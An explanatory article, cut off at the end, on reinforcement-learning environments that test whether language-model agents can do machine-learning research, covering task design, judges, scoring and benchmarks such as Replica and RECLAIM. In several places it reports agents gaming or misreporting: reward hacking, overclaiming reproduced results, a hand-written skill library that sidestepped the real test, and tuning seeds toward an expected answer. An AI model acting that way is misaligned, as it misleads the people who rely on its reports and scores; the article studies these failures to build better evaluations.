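# Reinforcement-learning environments that test whether language-model agents can do new machine-learning research

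## What is a research environment, and what counts as new research inside one?

A research environment is a packaged research problem for an AI agent. It includes a written task, the necessary software and data, a limit on time or computing power, and a method for scoring the agent's work. Most of the problems come from machine learning. The agent may have to raise the accuracy of an image classifier or find a better way to train a small language model. Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe *MLGym* as the first such environment with the interface of Gym, a standard toolkit for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the kind of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. University groups and companies have since built many other research environments, some to measure what agents can do and some to train them.

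The subject matters for AI safety because, if AI systems could do the research that produces their successors, each generation might speed up the next, and people would have less time to find the faults in one system before another replaced it. Owen and Bye (2026) point out in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that many people, including the AI companies, say such self-improvement could be extremely dangerous. In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies, and note that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way. A research environment can measure whether an agent can carry a project from an idea to a working result, which full automation would certainly require, but it cannot settle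 whether full automation will happen.

### Agents, harnesses and rollouts

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the agent stops or runs out of budget. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so the harness summarises or drops older material when the record of a long project exceeds that limit. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and the model together. A higher score may therefore come from an improvement in either.

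One complete attempt at a task is a rollout (other writers use "trial" or "trajectory"). Rollouts of the same agent on the same task differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and a small early difference can change what the agent does later. So it matters whether a result describes a typical rollout or the best of several. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its rollouts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, in Anthropic's worked example. If only the best of three rollouts counts, the same agent will succeed about 98% of the time.

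When training uses the judge's score, the score becomes a reward, a number that determines which rollouts training makes more likely. In classical reinforcement learning, as Barber and Denain explain in an early-2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, an "environment" covers the way actions change the situation, the rule for rewards and the range of starting situations, and a "task" is one starting situation. People who work with language models use "environment" more loosely, sometimes for a single software container with one task in it and sometimes for a whole collection. Most research environments hold one problem each, with its own data and judge, so "environment" and "task" mean nearly the same thing for them.

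### Prompt, tools, data and judge

In an invented example, a small language model scores 60 out of 100 on a set of test problems after standard post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned to predict text learns to follow instructions or solve problems. This standard method is the baseline, and an agent must find a better one. Researchers have already published a method that brings the same model to 64, which the environment's builders have withheld from the agent. This is the reference method. Repeating one of these training runs with different random numbers typically moves the score by about 0.8 points (one standard deviation), a variation called seed noise.

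The prompt gives the agent its goal, the rules and usually the score to beat. In the invented task, the goal would be to beat 60 by changing the training method, and the rules would forbid changing the test problems or switching to a larger model. Writing the prompt takes some care because it is easy to leave in a hint about the answer. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a system in which builder agents turn a published paper into an environment, which includes writing a problem definition that states the task and its constraints without leaking a solution.

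Tools determine what the agent can do about the problem. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), where agents work on the code of published papers, they can run shell commands and Python programs, edit files and ask for intermediate scores. Each task runs in an isolated container with one Nvidia H100, a processor for training AI models, and the agent has a limited budget of time and of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. These limits are as much a part of the problem as the prompt, because they rule out methods that would need a hundred processors and penalize an agent that spends most of its time on one bad idea.

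The data usually comes with starter code, including a working version of the baseline. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that had won recognition at machine-learning conferences in 2025, kept each paper's datasets, evaluation scripts and baselines, and removed the code for its proposed method. They then put the missing methods back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations, which shows that a good solution can reach the reference score in the environment as packaged. *DeltaML-Bench* has much the same parts but also gives the agent the paper, so the agent has to build on a method it can read, whereas in *ResearchGym* it has to come up with one.

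A judge may be a program, a language model with a rubric (a written list of criteria), or a person. Anthropic describes programs as fast, cheap and objective, but liable to reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. It says that language models can judge open-ended work, though their verdicts vary and need checking against human ones, and that human experts are the best judges but slow and expensive. A program can often judge machine-learning research because the result is a number on a test set. Builders still have to decide how much of the evaluation the agent can see. ResearchGym lets agents call the grading script while they work, while *Scientist World* keeps part of its evaluation hidden. A hidden part is useful when an agent has fitted its method to the questions it could see.

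Several papers define these parts mathematically. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) defines a task as a tuple T = (q, d, C, V), where q is the specification in ordinary language, d describes the dataset, C is the starter code with the baseline, and V is the evaluator, which returns a single number for any submission. In the invented task, q is the prompt, d describes the training problems, C is the code for the standard method, and V trains the model with the agent's method and tests it. The tools belong to an execution environment around the tuple, where the agent has at most H rounds. In each round, the agent reads what has happened so far, writes out some reasoning and takes one action, which may be to inspect or edit a file, run a command or submit a solution. It may submit many times, and its result for the rollout is the highest score V returned.

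Other authors divide an environment into different parts. Garikaparthi and colleagues include a starter repository, a task description and a grader, with optional time and money budgets; their task on text processing for materials science allows 12 hours and $10 of model use. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, a practitioner's guide, lists tasks, harness, verifier, state management and configuration. They disagree mainly about the harness. If it is part of the environment, as in Lee's scheme, two agents with different harnesses have faced different environments, and their scores are not directly comparable. Garikaparthi and colleagues keep it outside so that agents of any design can attempt the same task. That seems better for a test, provided that people report the harness used with each score.

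### Training, testing and making data

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build environments, and found three main uses for environments. A lab can train a model by reinforcement learning, with the judge's scores as rewards. It can run a benchmark, which produces the same scores but leaves the model unchanged. Or it can collect successful rollouts and train a model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Training is the dominant use, and an employee of one startup estimated that customers asked for it perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as benchmarking. Most of this market is for coding and office work, and research is a small part of it, but research environments also serve all three purposes. Cai and colleagues used theirs to collect about 34,000 rollouts by OpenAI's GPT-5 across 555 automatically generated tasks, and kept 17,000 of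 them to train smaller models. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, train agents to replicate papers.

A good test can make a poor training task. If every agent fails a solvable benchmark problem, that is still a finding. The same problem is nearly useless for training because of the arithmetic of the training algorithm, so Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks where a model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

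*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for training models on mathematics. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the judge gives each attempt a reward r. The algorithm then uses the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards to compute an advantage for each attempt, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, for example, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

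Later variants treat the standard deviation differently. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, with DAPO, which discards groups in which all rewards are equal. For right-or-wrong rewards, the paper proves that the standard deviation determines the size of the training update, so a group split evenly between right and wrong produces the largest update.

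This method is harder to use on research tasks for two reasons. First, each question needs many attempts, and a research attempt can take a lot of compute. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, which is manageable when an attempt is a page of algebra. If an attempt occupies a processor for a day, a single group takes 64 processor-days. Second, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the scores. Suppose four rollouts of the invented task end at 60.6, 60, 60 and 59.4. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if the scores had been 66, 60, 60 and 54. With seed noise of 0.8 points, the first set of scores may differ only by luck, and the algorithm would reinforce the lucky rollout as strongly as a real discovery.

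Loopholes also do more damage in training than in a benchmark. They allow reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure, for example by looking up the answer. A hack spoils a benchmark result, but a careful reader of the record may catch it. In training, the algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat the hack. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

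### New to the world, new to the model, or absent from the environment

"New" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a claim that an agent has done new research depends heavily on which one applies. A method may be new to the world, meaning nobody has found it before. It may be new to the model, meaning people know it but it was not in the model's training data. Or it may only be missing from the environment, so the agent cannot find it in the files or look it up with its tools.

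Researchers have already published the withheld method in the invented example, so it is not new to the world. Whether it is new to the model depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff before the paper has to work the method out, but a model from the following year may be able to reproduce it from its training data. Builders can remove every trace of the method from the environment's files and block internet access, but they can't keep the method new to later models.

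Nathani and colleagues offer a scale that helps to place these meanings. At level 0, an agent reproduces existing papers. At level 1, which their own benchmark tests, it improves on a baseline that is not the state of the art. At level 2, it matches the state of the art with access only to literature from before the invention, and without the paper or code that achieved it. At level 3, it makes a novel contribution worthy of a leading conference. This is the first level that requires something new to the world. At level 4, it identifies the key research questions itself and makes a groundbreaking contribution. At level 5, it pursues a research agenda for months or years. As worded, level 2 restricts only what the agent can access, so it does not exclude a model that has memorised the paper.

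Most tests aim at level 2 and try to close that gap, so that their methods are new to the model and absent from the environment. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that probably appeared after the knowledge cutoffs of widely used models, then checked by hand that no hint of the solution remained in the code. Owen and Bye say their InnovationEval targets an innovation that is "novel (to them)", meaning to the models, and they cut off internet access.

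Accepting rediscoveries, rather than requiring results that are new to the world, has practical advantages. A published answer proves that the problem has a solution and shows how much improvement is possible. On an open problem, failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability because there may be nothing to find, and experts must search the literature before anyone can call a success new. An agent that doesn't know a method also has to do much the same work to find it whether or not someone else found it first.

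That argument is weakest on the choice of problem. Someone chose the question, the baseline and the measure of success because a paper had already shown that the question was fruitful. The agent therefore skips a part of research that many scientists would call the hardest. A good result is evidence that the agent can solve a well-posed research problem, but much weaker evidence that it could have posed one.

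### How much of the human improvement did the agent find?

A published answer also gives the score a natural scale. The normalised gain, g, is the agent's improvement over the baseline divided by the reference method's improvement over it:

g = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

If an agent reaches 60.6 in the invented task, then g = (60.6 − 60) / (64 − 60) = 0.15, which means it achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. An agent that leaves the baseline unchanged gets 0, one that matches the reference gets 1, and one that makes the model worse gets a negative number.

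Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the reference score instead of measuring from the baseline. By that measure, the same agent gets 60.6 / 64, or about 0.95, but an agent that did nothing would get 60 / 64, or about 0.94. The ratio is a legitimate way to put different tasks on one scale, and unlike g, it stays stable when the reference barely beats the baseline. But g is much more informative about whether an agent has discovered anything, and the two numbers should never appear side by side as if they measured the same thing.

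Seed noise needs converting to the same scale. In the invented task, 0.8 points is a fifth of the four-point gap, or 0.2 in units of g, so a single result of 0.15 is smaller than the ordinary variation between two runs of an identical method. Keeping the best of many submissions makes it even easier to mistake noise for improvement. Suppose an agent does no research and just retrains the unchanged baseline ten times, submitting every run. If the noise follows a bell curve, its best score will be about 61.2 on average. That is a normalised gain of 0.31, about twice the gain of the agent that scored 60.6.

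## How is a replication environment built, part by part?

Normalised gain works only when a task ends in a number that the agent can raise. In a replication environment, the agent instead repeats a published experiment to see whether the same result appears. The builders know the answer, but they must still decide how close a match must be and what the agent should do when the original experiment is too expensive to repeat. Replica, an environment that Falck and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is a useful example because they published its prompts, three of its rubrics and a study of its judge. Each task gives the agent a paper with one figure removed. The agent has an hour to run the experiment behind the figure and recreate the figure.

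Nathani and colleagues place replication at level 0 on their scale, since the paper being replicated explains the method. It still takes some research skill, because papers report what worked and leave out the failed attempts and many of the settings. The agent has to fill those gaps by experiment, which is why Falck and colleagues regard replication as a step towards original research.

### From 100 papers to 310 tasks

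Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can read images as well as text, does most of the task building. It scans a paper for results plots and their captions, then draws a box around each plot. A checking step sends badly placed boxes back for repair, and the pipeline then permanently deletes the boxed area from the PDF. A finished task consists of the caption, the redacted paper and the extracted figure, which the builders call the "gold plot" and keep for the judge.

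People then inspected every task and threw out those in which part of the figure was still visible, the figure did not show results, or the pipeline had picked the wrong caption. They missed some problems, and near the end of training the team had to fix the captions in 17% of tasks. This is fairly serious because the caption is the agent's most direct description of the figure it has to draw.

The 100 papers produced 310 tasks. Of these, 242 are for training and come from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The other 68 are for testing and come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as materials science and weather forecasting. A paper contributes between 1 and 13 tasks, with a median of two, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. Falck and colleagues estimate that the pipeline could produce 36,000 tasks a year from the papers at three large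 machine-learning conferences.

Some published results do not replicate. Replica's builders chose well-known papers, partly so that human experts could assess the attempts more easily, and they think this choice has mostly avoided the problem. With a random sample of recent papers, the judge would have to work out whether a failure to replicate came from a poor attempt or an unreliable original result.

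Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, accepted more of that risk. They selected 100 papers from a sample of 1,000 from NeurIPS 2025 and gave agents whatever the papers' authors had released. When the release included code, data and a trained model, the best of four agents reproduced 41% of the results. When it included no code, the best agent reproduced 15%. None of the four models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest agents, but the gap between the rates is probably due at least partly to the tasks. Replica's rules put every agent in the harder position, because it may read the paper but not use any existing code derived from it.

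### Five tools and a coding agent

Every rollout starts in a fresh container with Python and common machine-learning libraries. The agent must produce a figure and a write-up, and save successive versions of its code so the judge can follow the work. It must implement the paper's main new idea itself but can use standard libraries for everything else.

Faraday, the agent that Falck and colleagues trained on Replica, has five tools for editing files, reading files, listing directories, searching text and running shell commands. The shell gives it access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and debugs the programs. Faraday's instructions forbid it to write code itself. It decides what to test, describes the job to Codex and checks the results, sometimes with several jobs running at once. Codex cannot see Faraday's conversation or the task prompt, so a vague request can produce a working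 program for the wrong experiment.

The harness around Faraday is deliberately simple. It never summarises or drops old material, and if the record outgrows the model's context, the rollout ends and the judge scores whatever the agent has produced. This design makes a rollout easy to inspect afterwards, but it limits a project to roughly eight hours even with the context at its maximum, according to Falck and colleagues.

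Using a coding agent as a tool lets the builders train a fairly small model to make research decisions while a much larger one does the programming. The drawback is that the score reflects both models, so a better score may come from better code. Comparisons with other agents are also between whole systems, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 get the same materials and the same one-hour limit but run in their own companies' harnesses.

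### Why a small budget makes the agent design an experiment

The agent has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200, an Nvidia AI processor that can be split into isolated slices. According to Nvidia's *Supported MIG Profiles*, the smallest slice has a seventh of the processor's computing units and an eighth of its memory, or about 18 gigabytes. An hour on that slice equals less than nine minutes on the whole processor. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing time, so the agent often cannot simply follow the paper's instructions.

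If the original experiment is too large to run, the agent's instructions are to run the most faithful smaller version it can and explain what it changed. The agent loses marks for shrinking an experiment it could have run in full. So it has to estimate the resources the original needs, then work out which parts of the experiment the claim depends on and which it can cut.

One task comes from a 2002 paper by Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber on LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The network has to measure the gaps between spikes in a signal. The paper proposes "peephole" connections, which let the parts of the network that control its memory read what is stored there, and claims that these connections help the network learn precise timing. According to the task's rubric, the missing figure shows how much training the network needs as the gaps get longer,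 with and without peepholes.

An agent short of time could try fewer gap lengths and repeat each run fewer times. The results would be noisier, but they would still compare the two networks on the right problem. If the agent trained only the peephole network, or switched to recognising handwritten digits, it would also save time, but it would lose the comparison the figure is meant to show and have no evidence for the claim.

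Agents do make the second kind of mistake. Another task is based on Voyager, an agent that learns skills in the game Minecraft and stores them in a library. The figure shows whether those skills help with new problems. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the library by hand and included the skills needed for the target problems. The program ran, but it didn't test whether an agent could learn a skill in one place and use it in another.

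The small budget also makes training practical. Faraday's training used groups of eight rollouts per task, and a full-length group occupies a whole H200 for a little over an hour, not counting the processors that run the language models. However, the small budget rules out any result that appears only in large models or long training runs. Falck and colleagues did try eight tasks with up to eight hours and eight larger processors, but they had not checked their judge against human ratings at that scale.

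Builders can avoid much of this problem by choosing the smaller experiment themselves. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues looked for the reported experiment that needed the least compute but still supported the main claim, fixed one number from it as the target, and set the compute budget to fit. One target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance. The budget averages about 25 hours on an H100, compared with a seventh of an hour on an H200 in Replica. A fixed target makes success much easier to define, but 76 of the 400 attempts ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed it. Nobody can say how many of those misses were due to the agent rather than seed noise or different hardware, because no person had repeated the experiments on the same machines.

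Those agents do not seem to have been short of computing power. They used only 18% of what they had, and in the most compute-intensive group of papers they used 6% and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Agents in Replica may behave the same way. Falck and colleagues had a language model review Codex's attempts and write better instructions for it. According to those instructions, agents were submitting with 40 minutes or more unused, and should not stop with more than about five minutes left. If that is typical, the one-hour limit in Replica matters mainly because it affects which experiment the agent plans, and less because time runs out.

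### A rubric written without the answer

Replica judges each task with its own rubric, which Claude Opus 4.7 writes from a short set of general instructions. A rubric is needed because each agent may run a different smaller experiment, so the judge cannot just compare numbers with the original. The judge also cannot rely on a matching picture, because an agent could draw one without doing the experiment.

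The rubric covers five dimensions:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original;
- how well it supports the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment really implements and tests what the paper describes;
- whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power;
- whether it followed the rules and reported its work honestly.

The judge scores each dimension between 0 and 1, and the average is the score for the rollout. Most dimensions come with examples of work that deserves 0, 0.5 or 1. In the LSTM task, an agent gets 0.5 for resemblance if it draws the right axes but only one of the two curves. For implementation, it gets 0 if it trains only one kind of network, and it can get 1 with fewer repetitions than the paper used.

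The builders hide the original figure from the model that writes the rubric, so that the criteria concern the paper's claim and not exact numbers or axis ranges. But the model has to infer what the figure looks like. In the LSTM rubric, it infers that there should be two curves partly because another figure in the same section has two. If an inference like that is wrong, an agent could lose marks for drawing the figure correctly. The judge sees the original, so it might notice the error, but it also has instructions to follow the rubric.

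The builders hide the rubric from the agent too. An agent that could read it might do just enough to satisfy each line, and training would encourage that. The prompt gives the agent the general standards, but not which details will earn marks in a particular task.

A high score doesn't always mean that the paper's result replicated, so an average score of 0.7 doesn't imply a 70% replication rate. In the LSTM task, an agent can get full marks for the claim even if its smaller experiment fails to show the expected difference, as long as it makes the comparison and states the problem clearly. This seems right for training, since the alternative would reward agents for getting the expected answer by any means.

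A more general weakness is that language models differ considerably in the rubric criteria they write, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). The survey discusses *Learning to Judge*, in which Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi found that models can write sensible criteria and apply their own criteria consistently. But it calls writing a rubric once and using it with every model a mistake. In Replica, a model from Anthropic writes the rubric and one from OpenAI applies it, so another pair of models might well rank the same attempts differently.

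### Ten minutes to check an hour of work

The judge is a coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5. It works in the same container as the agent it judges, with the same tools and computing power. It has the code and its earlier versions, the full record of the rollout, and the original figure, so it can catch problems that a reader of the write-up would miss, such as a curve plotted from hard-coded values. It can also rerun the code, but it has only ten minutes, so it cannot repeat an experiment that took most of an hour.

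Other builders have made a different trade-off. The judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) is also a coding agent, but it has a nominal 90 minutes per task, and up to three and a half hours when it needs to rerun more of the work. That is reasonable for a benchmark. But Replica's judge scores every rollout three times in the later stages of training, and judging at that length would use more resources than the research itself.

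Salunkhe and colleagues, by contrast, never let their judge rerun an experiment. The judge traces each reported number back to the run that produced it, and recalculates results from saved files when the record is unclear. Even this is much better than trusting the agent. The agents claimed 128 successes, and the judge confirmed 73. Some agents also claimed too few, including the strongest, which claimed 19 successes when the judge credited it with 27.

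### How far the judge agrees with people

In two studies, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 experts, who had PhDs or were working on them. The figures on agreement between judges and people come from the first study, in which 19 experts produced 76 rankings. For each ranking, an expert ordered six attempts at the same task without knowing which agent had made them. The researchers compared these rankings with those of the rubric judge and those of a plain judge, which used the same model but one set of general instructions for every task.

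They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of attempts and asks whether two rankings put the pair in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Six attempts make 15 pairs, and a τ of 0.30 means that two rankings put about 65% of those pairs in the same order.

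| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Plain judge with itself, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| One human expert with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with human experts | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Plain judge with human experts | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric makes the judge more consistent, which is useful because training can amplify noise in the scores. In a separate check on 128 rollouts, averaging three scores from the rubric judge removed about as much noise as averaging eight from the plain one. But consistent scores can still be wrong. If the judge overrates well-written reports, it will do so in all three scores, and averaging them will not correct the error.

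The evidence that the rubric judge agrees with people is much weaker. Its τ of 0.19 is close to the plain judge's 0.15, and both are below the modest agreement between two experts. But these numbers probably understate how well either judge does on an ordinary task, because the researchers picked tasks on which the two judges disagreed, so that they could tell which was closer to human opinion. They started with 131 tasks that an expert could reasonably assess, kept those with widely spread scores, and took the ten with the most disagreement.

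This choice pulls both results towards zero. When the two judges rank a pair of attempts in opposite orders, an expert can agree with only one of them, so the judges' average agreement with any expert across such pairs is exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Even a good judge will look poor on a set of tasks full of these pairs.

The direct comparison does not settle which judge is better. On pairs where the judges clearly disagreed, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but the p-value was 0.109, meaning that a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in nine if the experts had no preference. Falck and colleagues head their discussion of the study with the claim that the judge "reliably captures human taste", which is stronger than these results support. A random sample of tasks would give a fairer estimate of agreement, which might be considerably higher.

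The second study's results are more favourable to the judge. Eleven experts made 41 rankings of three attempts each, using only cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both Claude and Codex. They put Faraday first in 71% of the rankings, compared with the 33% expected by chance. So the experts usually agreed with the judge when it gave Faraday a wide lead. Much of what an agent learns in training depends on narrower gaps, which this study did not test.

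Salunkhe and colleagues' judge appears to agree with human graders far better, with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines how often people confirm the judge's verdict of "reproduced" with how many of the results that people call reproduced the judge also finds. But their graders only had to decide whether an attempt had properly reached a fixed number. Because the score is a different measure of an easier judgement, it tells us little about how well Replica's judge works. It does show what builders can gain by fixing the target in advance, though the agent then no longer chooses the experiment.

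### Open internet access and a known conclusion

Replica's agents can use the internet freely, which is unusual for a test with published answers. They need it to download datasets and models, and to query the commercial language models that some papers study. The prompt forbids them to look up the original paper or use anyone's implementation of it, though they may use code from the papers it cites. The judge enforces these rules by reading the record of the rollout. Removing the figure makes copying easier to detect, because an agent would have to download the figure to copy it, and the download leaves a trace.

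Whether this is enough depends on how often the judge detects violations and how much each one lowers the score. With five equally weighted dimensions, a zero for integrity lowers the average by only 0.2, and an agent might gain more than that elsewhere by copying working code. The prompt for Faraday includes a warning that fabricated results will score zero, but a plain average would not produce that score. Salunkhe and colleagues built such a rule into their scoring program, so a serious violation, such as copying a number from the paper, makes the whole score zero. This removes the incentive to cheat for a higher score, but a false accusation would also reduce an honest agent's whole score to zero.

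A leak also does less damage in a replication task than in one like Owen and Bye's, where the agent has to find a method itself and has no internet access. Replica's agents already have the method, so a leak mostly saves them the work of implementing it.

The paper's text and caption also usually state what the experiment found, so even with an internet filter, the agent knows which curve should do best before it runs anything. This helps an honest agent find mistakes, because a result that contradicts a well-known paper often means a bug. It also lets a less careful agent adjust the training time or random seed until it gets the expected result. Falck and colleagues have tried altering the papers so that the published result is no longer the target, but in the ordinary tasks the agent always has a conclusion to aim for. A researcher testing a new idea has to decide whether a disappointing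 result means a bug or a bad idea without knowing what the result should be.

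## Why is a technique with no public recipe a harder test than a known one?

An agent in Replica is given the paper, so it starts with the method and usually the conclusion. Without the paper, the agent has to find the method on its own. That makes the task harder and changes what a good score is evidence of, because an agent can reach the same score in quite different ways.

### Recall, implementation and discovery

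An agent in the invented task could raise the small model's score from 60 to the same 64 in any of three ways. It could remember the published method from its training data (recall), read a description of the method and turn it into working code (implementation), or work out for itself what to change (discovery).

Recall, implementation and discovery overlap in practice. Discovery always needs implementation, because an idea gets no reward until its code runs. Recall also helps with implementation, because a model trained on descriptions of a popular method was probably also trained on many people's code for it, including the usual bugs and their fixes.

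A recipe is a public description of how to carry out a method, such as a paper, a tutorial or a code repository. If the model's training data contained no recipe and the agent can't find one with its tools, recall can't explain a success. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have thought of the right idea, or it may have had the idea and broken the training code. The second explanation is plausible, since Cai and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models proposed novel ideas but struggled to implement them reliably.

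Running the same task with and without the recipe helps distinguish an agent that lacks the idea from one that can't carry it out. If the agent's normalised gain is 0.1 without the recipe and 0.9 with it, the agent could do the work but lacked the idea. If the gain only rises from 0.1 to 0.2 with the recipe, the agent would have failed even with the right idea. If the gain is 0.9 in both cases, the agent either discovered the method or remembered it, and only a technique that is new to the model can rule out memory.

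In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built this comparison into 20 tasks from 14 papers. They removed each paper's key novelty from its code, along with the code's edit history, and wrote an optional hint that turns the task into replication. They estimate that an experienced researcher who follows the hint can get about 80% of the score. They switched the hint off for the main evaluation and planned a separate run in which the agent reads it at the start. Owen and Bye likewise supply the paper in some runs of InnovationEval.

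### How much the agent receives

Environments differ in how much of the work they leave to the agent. Those that leave the least only require it to run finished code. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces an intermediate design, AutoExperiment, made by deleting functions from working research code.

| What the agent receives | Example | What it still has to do |
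|---|---|---|
| Paper, finished code, data and trained model | Salunkhe and colleagues' easiest tasks | Get the code running and measure the right thing |
| Paper and code with functions missing | Kim and colleagues | Rewrite the missing functions |
| Paper and complete code | *DeltaML-Bench* | Improve on the paper's result |
| Paper only | Falck and colleagues | Write the code and run the experiment |
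| Research question, data and baselines | Garikaparthi and colleagues | Find a method and make it work |

The table is ordered from most material to least, but the need for discovery does not rise steadily down it. DeltaML-Bench gives the agent a lot of material, but the paper explains how to build the baseline, not how to beat it. An agent given only a paper has less material, but that paper describes the method it has to build.

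The bottom row also has a weakness if the judge compares the agent's findings with those of the original paper. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) argues that an answer key written in advance measures how well an agent recovers known findings, because a judge can't easily credit a sound claim that the source never made. Tasks with a numerical score mostly avoid this problem, because an agent that reaches 64 by an unexpected method gets the same credit as one that rediscovers the withheld method.

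Salunkhe and colleagues' strongest agent did worse the less it was given, and reproduced 27% of results when it had the code but had to train the model itself. But the papers also differed depending on how much the agent was given, and those without code may be harder for other reasons. Varying what the agent receives while keeping the papers the same is more informative.

### Deleting functions from working code

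Kim and colleagues took four papers that other researchers had already replicated and picked out 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, that the experiments depend on. They then deleted one to five functions at a time. The agent received the rest of the code, the command that runs each experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It passed if every result came within 5% of what the original code produces.

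With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o passed 35.3%. With two missing, the rates were 9.6% and 8.5%, and with five they were close to zero for most models. Kim and colleagues take the drop as a sign of how much harder the work gets as it approaches replication from scratch, but most of it probably comes from multiplying the chances of getting each function right. If an agent gets any one function right 36% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get two right 13% of the time and five right less than 1% of the time. Mistakes on functions from the same paper aren't really independent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that long tasks are hard largely because small errors accumulate.

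With one function missing, having the paper made little difference to GPT-4o, which passed 35.3% of tasks with it and 34.1% without it, because it could often infer the missing function from the surrounding code. With four functions missing, it failed completely without the paper. Working code can therefore serve as a recipe even when no one has described the method in words. A builder who deletes a method but leaves the functions that call it may leave much of that recipe in place.

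The agents often had trouble implementing even these short functions. Their first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time. When GPT-4o had to follow a fixed sequence of steps without repeated debugging, its pass rate was only 8.3%. In a task with no recipe, an evaluator could easily mistake a crash like this for a lack of ideas.

### Known speed-ups, with and without hints

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) varied the recipe itself. They used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, the agent gets the code for one record and tries to make it faster, with the next human record as the reference.

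The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

FSR = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

This is normalised gain, with the signs reversed because a lower time is better. If the old record was 10 minutes, the next was 8, and the agent gets to 9.5, it has recovered 0.25 of the improvement.

Agents could receive no hint or any of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-code), a plain-language description, or a short imitation of a research paper. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was generally the best of the four models when it had hints. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search.

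| Hint | Share of the human speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| Description | 16–26% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

Even in the best case, an agent given the recipe recovered less than half of the speed-up. An agent that thought of every idea itself would still have to implement it, so o3-mini's low scores without hints are weak evidence that it lacked ideas. The short paper described the right change but hardly helped. Pseudocode helped much more, probably because it supplies part of the implementation as well as the idea. The gap between runs with and without a recipe therefore depends on how the builder writes the recipe, and is not a pure measure of discovery.

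DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model, generally recovered less of the speed-up with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it attempted complicated changes and produced broken code. It did much better with all three hints together.

The task based on the twelfth record relies on FlexAttention, a software module released in August 2024, possibly after the knowledge cutoffs of R1 and o3-mini. Zhao and colleagues gave both models a blog post that explained the module with examples. With the post, R1's score fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and o3-mini's from 0.10 to 0.06. This is a single task, but it suggests that reading about a technique helps a model much less than having seen it many times in training. If so, an unfamiliar technique is harder to implement as well as harder to discover, and it remains a harder test than a well-known one even when the agent is given the recipe.

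The agents also struggled to build on their own work. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speed-up. When it continued from its own code, it recovered about 20% of the second and none of the third.

### A similar comparison with 2026 models

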